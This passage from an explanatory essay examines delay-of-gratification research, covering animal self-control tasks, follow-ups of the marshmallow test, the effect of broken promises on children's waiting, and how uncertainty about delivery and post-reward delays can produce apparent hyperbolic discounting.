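One explanation is that movements compete. A pigeon pecking a second key isn't pecking the first, whatever it feels about the food. *Effects of discriminative control and of emitting behavior different on self-controlled behavior* points out that in this type of task, researchers infer self-control from any behaviour incompatible with taking the small reward, so a bird that is merely busy counts as self-controlled. Competition between movements can't fully explain waiting in children, since a child thinking about something fun still has both hands free to ring the bell.

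Reflexes can also distort the measure. Pigeons tend to peck at things they associate with food, so the sight of food might set off a peck that happens to end the trial. Such pecks can make a bird look patient too. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *Contributions of elicitation to measures of self-control*, high rates of "self-control" in a later experiment that paired the colour of the key with food may have come from reflexive pecks rather than a preference for the delayed reward.

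An experimenter could test the first possibility by adapting Mischel's control groups, giving the bird the second key on trials where waiting earned nothing extra. If the bird still left the first key alone, the second key was just keeping it busy. If it took the food immediately, it had been waiting for the better food in the original task.

Logue (1988) notes that researchers have used pigeons to study "doing something else" and even "fun thoughts". Logue warns that the term "self-control" may encourage people to describe animals as if they were human, but also thinks that a term close to an experimenter's own experience can help generate ideas. If a simple process can explain why hiding the food helps a pigeon, it might also partly explain why hiding the marshmallow helps a child.

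### Tasks built for animals

Most animals can't follow spoken instructions, so experimenters build the choice into the way the food arrives. In the accumulation task, the animal has to leave a growing pile of food alone, and in the exchange task, it has to hold on to a piece of food until it can trade it.

In a reverse-reward task, the animal sees two piles of food and gets the one it does not point at, so it has to point at the smaller pile to get the larger. The task involves no delay, and it seems closer to what Miller and colleagues call motor self-regulation, which means stopping a tempting but counterproductive movement. They regard this as less demanding than delay of gratification, and note that researchers disagree about whether to call it self-control. A chimpanzee that keeps pointing at the larger pile has shown that it can't hold back a reach, but this is little evidence of how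 it values food that comes later.

Each task needs its own controls:

- In the accumulation task, an animal might let the food pile up because it isn't hungry or is slow to start. It should eat promptly when no more food is coming.
- In the exchange task, an animal might hold on to its food because it has learned to hand things over. It should eat what it has when the experimenter offers something worse in return.
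- In the reverse-reward task, an animal might fail because it can't tell the amounts apart or hasn't learned the reversed rule. It should pick the larger pile when it gets whichever pile it points at, and it should be able to learn the rule with objects that tempt it less than food.

*Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* has good examples of such controls. Toutouwai, songbirds from New Zealand, chose between a nearby soldier grub and a mealworm, which they preferred, farther away. They took the nearer food in about half of the test trials. When the nearer food was at least as good as the farther food, they almost always took it, so they were not going to the far side out of habit. They also ate a grub after every session, which shows that they still wanted the food they had passed up. Tests before and after the task found a small drop in their preference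 for mealworms, which would have made the grub slightly harder to resist by the end. The birds had to travel farther for the better food rather than wait longer, but the same checks would work for a delay.

Training creates a further problem. Animals can't wait for a better reward unless they know that waiting produces one, so an untrained animal that could wait would look as though it couldn't. *On the role of training in delay of gratification paradigms* explains that experimenters usually begin with delays of a few seconds and lengthen them in steps, but acknowledges that this gives the animals ample opportunity to learn and may affect their performance. The experimenter may therefore measure how well the animal learned the task rather than its self-control.

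Researchers have tested primates far more than birds. Chimpanzees and brown capuchin monkeys have done exchange, accumulation and delay-choice tasks. Miller and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and found only a few studies of crows and parrots, covering eight species, including ravens, carrion crows, kea and African grey parrots. Since then, researchers have also tested cuttlefish. Nine-month-olds tolerated delays of 50 to 130 seconds for better food, about as long as some chimpanzees and crows, and those that waited longer also did better on a learning test.

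Species can't reliably be ranked by these times because the tasks differ in the food, the training and whether the animal can see what it is waiting for. Mischel's results suggest that visibility alone can change a wait tenfold. *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* points out that animals of the same species also vary widely. Waiting can also be risky. Miller and colleagues note that a rival may get to the food first, a predator may interrupt the wait, or the food may disappear. A species that evolved under such risks might take the smaller-sooner option even if it had plenty of self-control.

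### Choosing to wait and holding out

Mischel's two stages correspond roughly to two kinds of waiting test. Delay choice tests record the decision to wait, and delay maintenance tests also record whether the subject completes the wait. If performance on both depended on a single capacity for self-control, subjects who did well on one should usually do well on the other.

There are good reasons to expect delay-choice and delay-maintenance tests to give different results for the same subject. An animal that always reaches for the larger amount will look patient in a delay-choice test, because a single reach commits it to the wait, but it may still be unable to leave a growing pile of food alone. A child who knows a good way to distract herself has an advantage in delay maintenance but gains little from it when she only has to state a choice.

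Some procedures record both the initial choice and whether the animal keeps waiting in the same trial. In *Responding during reinforcement delay in a self-control paradigm* (1984), eight pigeons chose between a small immediate reward and a large one whose delay increased. During the delay, pecking one key produced the small reward at once and pecking the other had no effect, so a bird could reverse its choice. Miller and colleagues describe a hybrid task in which the animal first chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. If it chooses the larger, the food accumulates piece by piece until the animal starts to eat.

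With such designs, researchers can distinguish three patterns that they could not tell apart with an ordinary test. A subject that chooses the small reward at the start may not want to wait. A subject that chooses the larger reward and then gives in may have failed to hold out despite still wanting it, or may have changed its mind. A subject that chooses the larger reward and gets it has both chosen to wait and held out.

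We need to know how reliable each test is before we can treat a weak correlation between the two kinds of test as evidence against a single capacity. In *Associations Among Food Delay of Gratification, Cognitive Measures, and Environment*, Giuliani and Kelly (2022) gave 88 children aged three to six two tests of delay maintenance. In one, the child had to leave a snack untouched on a napkin until a bell rang, up to 3 minutes later. In the other, the child had to hold a snack on the tongue without eating it for up to 30 seconds.

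The scores correlated at only 0.43, though both tests required the child to hold out against food. But the tests are noisy. Earlier research put the correlation between a child's scores on two occasions at about 0.5 for the napkin test and 0.58 for a group of measures that included the tongue test. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures:

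0.43 / √(0.5 × 0.58) ≈ 0.80

If the correction is right, the two tests measure largely the same thing, but unreliably. The correction is only approximate, because the reliability figures came from other children and one of them covered several measures together. Still, it shows how much noise can weaken a correlation. A correlation of 0.2 between a delay-choice test and a delay-maintenance test would be strong evidence of two separate capacities if each test gave nearly the same score when repeated, but much weaker evidence if it did not.

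### From age four to age 26

Mischel's test became famous mainly because of his team's follow-up studies of some of the children. Those who had waited longer at nursery school scored higher as teenagers on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and their parents described them as more competent and better at coping with stress. As adults they had a lower body mass index. Many people took this as evidence that the test measures a lasting capacity for self-control that helps people throughout life.

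The children came from one nursery school at a leading university, so the results might not hold for others. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) studied a larger and more varied group of American children and found that waiting longer at about four and a half predicted higher school achievement at 15, but the correlation was half the size of those in the original studies. It shrank by a further two thirds when they controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Links with behaviour at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant.

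Most of the difference in achievement was between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and those who could not. This fits poorly with the self-control account. If the test measured how well a child can manage a long wait, a child who lasted six minutes should do better later than one who lasted two. With a threshold at 20 seconds, the test seems more like a measure of whether a child can resist grabbing the snack at all, or can follow the instructions.

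A further follow-up analysed 702 of the children at age 26, using a plan the researchers had published in advance. Waiting time correlated at 0.17 with years of education and at −0.17 with body mass index, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in each. Once the researchers controlled for the child's background and early abilities, almost none of the links with education, earnings, debt, depression, drug use or other outcomes remained significant. Among Mischel's own subjects, traced to about the age of 40, waiting also had no detectable effect on attainment, though they were unusually wealthy, with an average net worth of $1.8 million.

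Defenders of the test have objected to controlling for cognitive ability. If self-control at age four helps a child concentrate, and concentrating helps the child do well on a cognitive test at the same age, then comparing only children with equal scores removes part of the effect of self-control along with that of intelligence. Giuliani and Kelly's results give this some support. Their two waiting tests correlated with most of the cognitive tasks they gave the same children, with significant correlations between 0.25 and 0.54. Other researchers reanalysed the data on the larger group and found that waiting was linked to several outcomes in adolescence, most strongly to problem behaviour at 15.

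The objection is stronger against some controls than others. A four-year-old's self-control can't have caused her mother's education, so controlling for family background doesn't remove the effects of self-control in the same way. The objection also doesn't explain why the correlation was only half the original size before Watts and colleagues added controls, or why the correlations at 26 were so small.

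A better defence may be that the shorter test lost information. The experimenters stopped the wait at 7 minutes, and just over half of the children lasted that long. So a child who could barely manage 7 minutes got the same score as one who could have waited an hour, as some children did in Mischel's pilot work. This would weaken any correlation that depended on differences among the most patient children. But if most of the predictive value lies in the first 20 seconds, a longer test might not add much.

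Self-control in a broader sense may still matter for later life. Long-running studies in New Zealand, Britain and the United States combined many measures of childhood behaviour, including attention and hyperactivity, and found that the combined measures predicted health, wealth and crime in adulthood even after controlling for intelligence and family income. A single wait for a snack may be a poor measure of that broader trait. Some of a child's waiting time may also reflect other motives, since children have waited nearly twice as long when told that their teacher would find out how long they lasted.

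The weak predictions count against the popular view of the test more than against Mischel's original account. In 1972, Mischel and colleagues argued against treating the ability to wait as a lasting trait on which people differ in every situation, because almost any child in their experiments could wait a long time under the right conditions. A child who sings to get through 15 minutes in one room may have no such trick in another. Her waiting time in the first room could then measure well how she coped that day without being much help in predicting how she will behave at 26.

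## Waiting as a measure of trust and expectation

The children in Mischel's experiments had only the experimenter's word that a better snack would come, and they didn't know when. On the expectation account, how long a child waits depends on how likely she thinks the snack is to come and how soon she expects it. Waiting makes sense only if the snack is likely to come soon enough to be worth the time. A child who doubts that it will may eat what is in front of her, even if she cares about the future and is good at resisting temptation.

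### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a girl can have one marshmallow now or two later. Two are worth twice as much to her as one, she doesn't mind the delay, and she will get nothing if the two never come. If *p* is the probability that they come, waiting is worth 2*p* marshmallows on average, so she should wait only if *p* is more than one half. More generally, the probability has to exceed the smaller reward divided by the larger. For a starling choosing between one pellet now and five later, a chance of just over one in five would be enough.

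Two broken promises could lower the girl's trust to that threshold. Suppose her belief about whether adults keep promises is a Beta(3, 1) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The two numbers work like a tally of 3 promises kept and 1 broken, so she expects an adult to keep a promise with probability 0.75. Each promise she sees an adult break adds one to the second number. After two, her belief is Beta(3, 3) and the probability is 0.5, which is the threshold. A third would lower it to 0.43, and she should eat the marshmallow. If the adult had kept the first two promises instead, the probability would have risen to 0.83.

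These numbers are invented. A girl with more experience of promises might start from Beta(30, 10), which also has a mean of 0.75, and two broken promises would lower that only to 0.71. How much a child's waiting changes after a disappointment therefore depends on both her earlier belief and how firmly she held it.

The threshold of one half also assumes that she loses the first marshmallow if the promise fails. In many versions of the test she doesn't, because it stays on the table. If nobody is going to take it, any chance of a second is worth waiting for unless the wait itself is bad for her. If the wait is as bad for her as losing *c* marshmallows, waiting is worth 1 + *p* − *c*, and she should wait only if *p* is greater than *c*. So the expectation account can't explain why a child gives up by doubt about the promise alone. She must also find the wait unpleasant, as Mischel thought children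 did, or fear that somebody will take the marshmallow she already has.

### Crayons, stickers and marshmallows

In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether evidence about an adult's reliability changes how long children wait for her. They ask readers to imagine a four-year-old in a crowded shelter who is used to stolen possessions and broken promises. For that child, "the only guaranteed treats are the ones you have already swallowed".

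The researchers recruited 28 children with an average age of four and a half and randomly assigned 14 to each of two groups. Every child began with an art project. A researcher put a jar of well-used crayons on the table and said the child could use them now or wait for a new set of art supplies. She left for two and a half minutes. In the reliable group, she came back with a large assortment of supplies. In the unreliable group, she came back with nothing, apologised, said she had made a mistake and helped the child open the old crayons.

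She then did the same with one small sticker and the promise of more and better ones. Children in the reliable group got five to seven large stickers on a theme their parents had picked, and the others got another apology. Kidd and colleagues wanted every child to wait on both occasions, so they used a jar that was hard to open and sealed the sticker in its envelope with superglue. All 28 children waited, so the two groups had the same practice at waiting and differed only in whether the promises were kept.

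The marshmallow test followed immediately. The researcher left one marshmallow in front of the child and promised two if it was still there when she came back, up to 15 minutes later. Two people who didn't know which group a child was in watched the videos and noted the first lick or bite.

| | Reliable researcher | Unreliable researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Children who waited all 15 minutes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

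The true difference in average waits may be larger, since some of the children who lasted 15 minutes could presumably have gone on.

Kidd and colleagues also checked whether the broken promises had simply put children in a bad mood. They measured how long each child smiled, how contented the child looked and how much the child moved during the first 30 seconds of the wait, and found no systematic difference between the groups.

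Kidd and colleagues compare both averages with waits of about 6 minutes in earlier studies, where children of similar age had no explicit evidence about the experimenter. On that comparison, kept promises doubled the wait and broken promises halved it. But the earlier children may have had some evidence, since those in Mischel and Ebbesen's study had practised calling the experimenter back four times before the test. Kidd and colleagues left out a signal for calling the experimenter back because practising it would have given the children information about the researcher's reliability. The difference between their own two groups is much better evidence than the comparison with earlier studies.

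### Other people's promises

A larger experiment, reported in Pesch and Koenig's *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018), found a smaller effect. In three groups of 25, 75 three- and four-year-olds did a similar art project and then took the marshmallow test.

In the baseline group, the experimenter said she wanted the child to have the best supplies and brought them. In a second group, she said the same but came back with nothing. In a third, she said she wanted the best supplies for herself and came back with another set that the child could use. Children waited an average of 734 seconds in the baseline group, 535 in the second and 394 in the third. Eighteen children in the baseline group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 10 in the second and 7 in the third.

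Pesch and Koenig's second group is the closest match to Kidd's unreliable group. Its average wait was about 3 minutes 20 seconds shorter than the baseline, compared with a gap of 9 minutes in Kidd's experiment. Kidd's estimate is rough because each group had only 14 children. Nine children in the reliable group waited the full time, against one in the unreliable group. That is a difference of 57 percentage points, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval from about 22 to 77. Pesch and Koenig's difference of 32 points is inside that range. Both experiments found that broken promises shorten waiting, and the smaller estimate is probably more accurate.

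A promise can also matter when it comes from another child. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025), in *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, tested 66 British five- and six-year-olds by video call. Each child sat at home with a favourite treat and watched a recording of a boy with a cookie, who appeared to be live on the same call. Both would get a second treat only if neither child ate before the experimenter returned.

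In one group, the boy said, "I promise I won't eat this cookie." In the other, he said, "I think I will eat this cookie." The children then waited for up to 10 minutes without being able to see him. They lasted an average of 403 seconds after the promise and 229 seconds after the other statement. Among the 48 children who were not distracted at home, the averages were 451 and 220 seconds. The promise also made younger children more likely to last the full 10 minutes, but not older ones. Koomen and colleagues suggest that this is because older children have seen more promises broken.

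The promise may have encouraged children to wait, or the remark about eating may have discouraged them. The experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference, because it had no group in which the boy said nothing about his cookie. The children may also have felt they owed something to a partner who had promised to wait, which is a different reason for waiting than expecting a treat.

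### Mood, liking and habit

Broken promises could shorten waiting without changing what a child expects, because a disappointed child may want something nice at once. *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification* cites evidence that a bad mood increases people's desire for immediate gratification, and Mischel's children gave up early when an experimenter encouraged them to think of sad things. Kidd's mood checks are only weak evidence against this explanation, because they covered just the first 30 seconds and, with groups of 14, could have missed a moderate difference.

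Pesch and Koenig asked children to rate their own mood and found no difference between groups either. But the second rating came at the end of the session, after every child had received a second marshmallow and completed several other tasks, so any bad mood could have passed by then.

Children may also have liked the experimenter less and lost interest in doing what she seemed to want. When Pesch and Koenig asked them how much they liked her, the answers didn't differ by group, but these too came after the second marshmallow. In three rounds of dividing five paper coins between her and a stranger, however, children in the baseline group gave her the larger share 72 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups. Giving her fewer coins looks more like resentment, or a judgement that she deserves less, than a prediction about whether she will bring marshmallows,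 and the same attitude may have shortened the waits.

However, the broken promises didn't affect whether children asked her where a hidden object was or believed her answer, so the children hadn't come to distrust her about everything.

An even simpler possibility is that children in Kidd's unreliable group had learned to expect nothing from waiting in this room, since they had waited twice and got nothing both times. An animal could learn this without understanding promises, so the result would be an example of the learned-strategy account.

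Other results are harder to explain this way. The children with Pesch and Koenig's selfish experimenter got other supplies after each wait. If success alone had strengthened the habit of waiting, they should have outlasted the children who got nothing, but their average wait was the shortest. The children in Koomen's study had no history of rewards or disappointments with the boy and responded to a single sentence. Pesch and Koenig also describe an earlier study in which preschoolers waited less for an experimenter who had lied about a transgression than for one who had told the truth. These children seem to have used what a person said or did to predict what that person would do next.

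An experimenter could separate the explanations by having one adult break the promises and another, whom the child has never met, offer the marshmallow. If the child has lost trust only in the first adult, the wait should return to its usual length. It should stay short if the child is in a bad mood, has a weakened habit of waiting, or believes that nobody in the building keeps promises. To distinguish that belief from the other two causes, the experimenter would also need to ask the child beforehand whether the new adult is likely to come back.

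### Does the effect count against self-control?

Kidd and colleagues also argue that differences in self-control are not the main cause of how long children wait. If they were, information about the researcher's reliability should have made no difference, and children with poor self-control should have eaten early in both groups.

An experiment that changes how much children trust an adult shows that trust affects waiting, but not how much of the difference between children in an ordinary test comes from trust, because the experiment creates differences in trust that an ordinary test may not contain. Suppose half of all children can resist a marshmallow for 15 minutes when they have a reason to, and the other half for only 3. Suppose also that any child who distrusts the adult sees no reason to wait and eats after 1 minute. The average wait is then 9 minutes with a reliable adult and 1 minute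 with an unreliable one, which is a very large effect of trust. Yet if all the children in an ordinary test trust the adult, the difference between those who wait 15 minutes and those who wait 3 comes entirely from self-control.

Self-control may also explain some of Kidd's results. Five of the 14 children in the reliable group ate before the 15 minutes were up, although the researcher had just kept two promises. They may have been unable to hold out, or they may still have doubted the researcher's promise.

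Kidd and colleagues also compare their effect with those of two methods used in earlier work to help children wait. Hiding the treats had added 3.75 minutes and suggesting ways to think about the larger reward had added 2.53, compared with 9 minutes in their own experiment. They take this as a sign that beliefs about reliability matter at least as much as the capacity for self-control, but say that further work will have to measure the contributions directly. The comparison depends on which earlier experiment is used, however. In Mischel and Ebbesen's first experiment, the gap between children who saw both snacks and those who saw neither was more than 10 minutes. A large effect may also only mean that the experimenters intervened forcefully.

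Mischel held that children first decide whether to wait, partly by judging whether they will get the better treat, so his account predicts Kidd's result. The result is a bigger problem for the popular reading of the test, which treats an early bite as a sign of weak self-control. It also suggests another explanation for the links between waiting at four and success later in life. A child from an unreliable home might learn to distrust promises and also do worse at school for other reasons. That would fit Watts and colleagues' finding that the links shrank when they controlled for family background, though so would many other explanations.

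### When giving up halfway makes sense

Doubt about whether a reward will come can explain why a child eats the marshmallow at once. It is less obvious why she would wait several minutes and then eat it. The girl in the earlier example knew that the wait would last 5 minutes, so her reason to wait grew with every minute. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience (2012)* argues that giving up after choosing to wait can be rational if the person is unsure how long the wait will be.

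Whether the girl should keep waiting depends on what the time she has already waited implies about the time left. Suppose first that she thinks the adult is equally likely to return at any moment between 0 and 15 minutes (a uniform distribution). If she has waited *t* minutes, the remaining wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15 − *t* minutes, so on average it is (15 − *t*)/2 minutes.

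Now suppose she thinks that most waits are short but a few are very long, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. One example gives a chance of (7.5/(7.5 + *t*))² that the wait lasts longer than *t* minutes. Half of such waits are over in about 3 minutes, but one in nine lasts longer than 15. The expected remaining wait after *t* minutes is 7.5 + *t*. The two beliefs start with the same average and then move in opposite directions:

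| Minutes already waited | Expected minutes left, uniform | Expected minutes left, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

If she is still waiting after 10 minutes under the heavy-tailed belief, this is probably one of the long waits.

Suppose that each minute of waiting is as bad for the child as losing a tenth of a marshmallow, and that lasting to the end earns her one extra marshmallow. With the uniform belief, the whole wait is as bad as losing 0.75 of a marshmallow on average, so it is worth starting, and it becomes more worthwhile the longer she stays. With the heavy-tailed belief, the chance that the adult will walk in during the next minute starts at about 22 per cent and keeps falling, reaching about 10 per cent after 12 and a half minutes. The expected gain from another minute then no longer exceeds the loss, so she should eat the marshmallow,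 even though her preferences have not changed and she was not mistaken to wait.

The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable develop this argument in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*. They report that in several relevant settings, the longer people have waited, the longer they expect the remaining wait to be. They also present a simple working model, based on such beliefs, that accounts for individual differences in the marshmallow test.

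In McGuire and Kable's laboratory experiments, described for instance in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, people learn from experience how delays are distributed. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* used a version of this task in which a worthless green token appears on a screen, then turns blue and becomes worth 10 cents after a random delay. The participant can sell the token at any time, even while it is worthless, and a new one appears about two seconds after the sale. Each block lasts 7 minutes, and participants keep what they earn. When the delays are heavy-tailed, participants can earn more by giving up quickly on a token that hasn't turned blue.

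People adjust how long they wait to the pattern of delays, in the right direction but imperfectly. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants who were still waiting were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment under heavy-tailed delays as under uniform ones. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* describes earlier findings that people adjust after only brief experience of a new set of delays, though some adjust much more than others. In *When to quit*, a study of depression, the best policy was to give up after 3 seconds, but participants who didn't quit immediately stayed about 2 to 3 seconds too long on average.

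These experiments show that adults learn how long waits tend to last and act on it. They are weaker evidence about the marshmallow test. A participant who gives up on one token gets to try another, which is a good reason to quit, whereas a child who eats the marshmallow has no second chance. Mischel also did not ask the children how much longer they thought the wait would last. If researchers can assume whatever belief fits a child's waiting time, they can make the model fit any result.

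Mischel's experiments on attention also pose a problem for the argument. Children who thought about the hidden treats gave up far sooner than those who thought about fun things, although both groups had the same information about when the experimenter would return. A defender could reply that a minute feels longer to a child who is thinking about a marshmallow, so she soon feels she has waited a long time and expects a long wait still to come. George and colleagues found no sign that people's sense of time matters in this way. They asked participants to press a key when they thought a given interval had passed, and neither the average error nor the consistency of the presses correlated noticeably with impatience in the task with real delays (0.08 and 0.06). However, their delays were fixed and short, so a sense of time could still matter in an open-ended wait.

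### A hyperbola from doubt alone

Uncertainty about delivery can also produce the hyperbolic curve that psychologists usually take as a measure of impatience. In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said (2018) gives the example of a promised reward that has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, which makes it worth 60 per cent of the same reward now. A curve of the chance that a reward will still arrive after each delay can therefore serve as a discount function, even for someone who has no preference between sooner and later.

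If the risk of losing the reward is constant and known, the discount curve is exponential. At a rate of λ per day, the chance that the reward survives *t* days is e^(−λ*t*). Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the curve is no longer exponential if the risk is constant but the subject doesn't know the rate.

Suppose, for example, that half of all promisers always deliver, while the other half are unreliable and their offers each have an even chance of falling through each day. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart should expect a promised reward to survive one day with probability 0.75, two days with probability 0.625 and three days with probability 0.5625. That probability falls by 25 per cent on the first day, 17 per cent on the second and 10 per cent on the third. Each promiser's daily risk stays the same, but most of the unreliable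 ones fail early, so an offer that has lasted three days probably came from a reliable one.

Sozou's version allows for any rate of risk from zero upwards. The subject thinks low rates more likely than high ones, according to an exponential distribution with an average of *k*. The probability density of a rate λ is then (1/*k*)e^(−λ/*k*). To find the overall chance that the reward survives until time *t*, one averages the survival chance over all possible rates:

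∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) × (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) dλ = (1/*k*) / (*t* + 1/*k*) = 1/(1 + *kt*)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, with *k* now standing for the average risk that the subject expects. Someone could value $100 in 100 days the same as $50 today because she is impatient, or because she cares about all dates equally but thinks there is an even chance that the researchers won't pay.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's argument to participants who doubt that the experimenter will pay them as promised and who may like or dislike risk. They show that researchers could mistake people who discount exponentially for hyperbolic discounters, and that greater tolerance of risk typically makes people's choices look more hyperbolic and more biased towards the present.

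This kind of doubt explains the shape of the curve better than it explains actual changes of mind. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and the choice is between one treat in 10 days and two treats in 12. At first, one treat is worth 1/11, or about 0.09, and two are worth 2/13, or about 0.15, so the subject prefers to wait. On day 10, a true hyperbolic discounter whose *k* is still 1 values the two treats at 2/3 and the immediate treat at 1, so she switches to the immediate one.

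Suppose a subject was only unsure of the risk, and the same risk threatens both options. If she can see that neither has fallen through in those ten days, she should lower her estimate of the average risk from 1 to 1/11 per day. The two treats are then worth 2/(1 + 2/11), or about 1.69, and she keeps waiting. With these beliefs, her preference should reverse only if she fails to learn from the delay or has a new reason for doubt. An experimenter can therefore get useful evidence by following one choice over time instead of using a questionnaire to record separate choices on one day.

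Without such evidence, a single choice can't distinguish how much subjects care about the future from how likely they think the later reward is to arrive. Suppose one subject cares about later rewards as much as present ones but thinks the chance of delivery is 40 per cent. Another is certain of delivery but gives later rewards 40 per cent of the weight of present ones. Both value two later treats at 2 × 0.4, or 0.8 of a treat now, so both take the single treat. The choice depends only on the product of the weight and the probability, so changing the amounts on offer won't separate them.

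An experimenter can separate doubt about the promise from a preference for earlier rewards by changing only the probability that the promised reward arrives. If the subject sees it arrive repeatedly and becomes almost certain that it will come, a subject who had only doubted the promise should begin to wait, while one who gives later rewards 40 per cent weight should still take the single treat. With an AI model, developers could try to change the expectation directly by fine-tuning (further training) and then see whether the model's choice changes.

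## Reward rate and the delay after the reward

A child usually takes the marshmallow test once, but a pigeon or a monkey makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times. Repetition gives the experimenter enough data to estimate how patient the animal is, but it also gives the animal a good reason to take the small reward, because the next trial may then start sooner.

Suppose a monkey can have one unit of juice after 1 second or two units after 5 seconds, and a new trial begins as soon as the juice arrives. Always taking the small reward brings 60 units a minute, and always waiting for the larger one brings 24. A monkey that wanted as much juice as possible by the end of the session would take the small reward every time. An AI agent that can start a new task as soon as it finishes one might look impatient for the same reason.

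Experimenters usually deal with this by adding a delay after the reward that makes all trials equally long. If each trial lasts 6 seconds, the monkey waits 5 seconds after the small reward and 1 second after the large one. It gets ten trials a minute whatever it chooses, so always taking the small reward brings 10 units a minute and always taking the large one brings 20. Many animals still take the small reward often, and researchers have generally read this as impatience or weak self-control.

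On the reward-rate account, the animals try to earn as much as possible over time but misjudge the delay after the reward. Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010), in *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys*, point out that equal-length trials follow an unnatural rule, in which a shorter delay before the reward means a longer one after it. An animal that never learns this rule will underestimate the total time the quick option takes.

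### Counting part of the trial

Suppose the monkey counts only *w* seconds after each reward, whichever option it chose. It then estimates the reward rate of the quick option as 1/(1 + *w*) and that of the slow option as 2/(5 + *w*), in units per second:

| Seconds counted after the reward (*w*) | Quick option | Slow option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
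| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The monkey takes the small reward whenever *w* is below 3 seconds, which is also the average of the two real post-reward delays, 5 seconds and 1 second. Waiting earns twice as much, but a monkey that hadn't noticed that the delay depends on its choice would be indifferent between the options if it estimated the average correctly, and would prefer the small reward if it underestimated the average.

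To an experimenter, this monkey looks like a hyperbolic discounter. For a reward of amount *A* after a delay *D*, the estimated rate can be rewritten as

*A*/(*D* + *w*) = (1/*w*) × *A*/(1 + *D*/*w*)

The factor 1/*w* is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher. Dropping it leaves the hyperbolic formula with *k* equal to 1/*w*. If the monkey counts 2 seconds after each reward, the fitted curve will show juice losing half its value in 2 seconds, even though the monkey has no preference for earlier juice.

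Behavioural ecologists noticed this connection long ago. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) describes how they first supposed that animals count the whole interval between trials, so that *w* is the length of that interval. But then animals would always choose the larger reward when trials were equally long, and they don't. Some ecologists then proposed that animals count only the delay before the reward. That makes *w* zero and *k* infinite, but every discounting study has measured a finite *k*. Animals therefore seem to count some, but not all, of the time after the reward.

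### How much monkeys count

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, tried to measure how much of the post-reward delay monkeys take into account. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes their standard task as having 6-second trials with an average post-reward delay of 3 seconds. In a second version, the delay was the same after either reward, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds. They fitted the monkeys' choices with a model that maximises long-run reward rate, in which the assumed post-reward delay, *w*, was free to vary. The fitted *w* was smaller than the true delay in the standard task and across the constant delays.

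The constant delays remove the unnatural rule that the delay depends on the monkey's choice. The monkey only has to learn how long the delay is, so an underestimate in this version can't come from failing to connect a choice with the delay that follows it.

Blanchard and colleagues also made the post-reward delay easier to notice. Kane and colleagues (2019) report in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* that measured discounting falls when experimenters signal the length of the delay or give a small extra reward at the end of it. Discounting can't easily explain the effect of the extra reward. If the extra reward follows both options and all trials are equally long, it arrives at the same time whatever the monkey chose, so a discounter has no reason to switch.

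The estimate of *w* still assumes that the monkeys were maximising their reward rate. Because the two formulas have the same shape, choices in the standard task can't show whether an animal with a *k* of 0.5 per second discounts steeply or counts 2 seconds after each reward. To find out, an experimenter has to change what happens after the reward. This should affect the choices of an animal that tracks its reward rate, but not those of one that discounts and considers only the next reward.

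Pearson's experiment made such a change with two rhesus monkeys. Each option appeared on a screen as a grey bar with a coloured stripe across it. The stripe's colour showed the amount of juice, and the length of bar above the stripe showed the delay before it arrived. The monkey chose an option by looking at it. The bar then shrank from the top, and the juice came when the top reached the stripe. In the ordinary version, the screen then went blank until the next trial. In the cued version, the rest of the bar showed the post-reward delay and kept shrinking until it ended. A third version was the same as the cued one but required the monkey to keep looking at the bar.

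In the ordinary version, the two monkeys had *k* values of 0.48 and 0.22 per second, so juice lost half its value in about 2 to 5 seconds. When the post-reward delay was shown, *k* fell to 0.11 in one cued version and 0.04 in the other, which lengthened the half-life to about 10 to 20 seconds. When the options differed only in the delay before or after the juice, the monkeys judged the difference from the bars correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

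These numbers say something about how much of the post-reward delay the monkeys were counting, if they were maximising reward rate. Suppose a monkey counts a fraction *f* of whatever delay follows its choice, in a trial of length *T*. The time it attributes to an option is *D* + *f*(*T* − *D*), which again gives hyperbolic choices, now with

*k* = (1 − *f*)/(*fT*)

If *f* is 1, *k* is zero and the monkey always takes the larger reward. For a 6-second trial, close to the 5.25 and 6.5 seconds that Pearson and colleagues used, *k* values of 0.48 and 0.22 mean that the monkey counts about 26 and 43 per cent of the delay. Values of 0.11 and 0.04 mean that it counts about 60 and 81 per cent.

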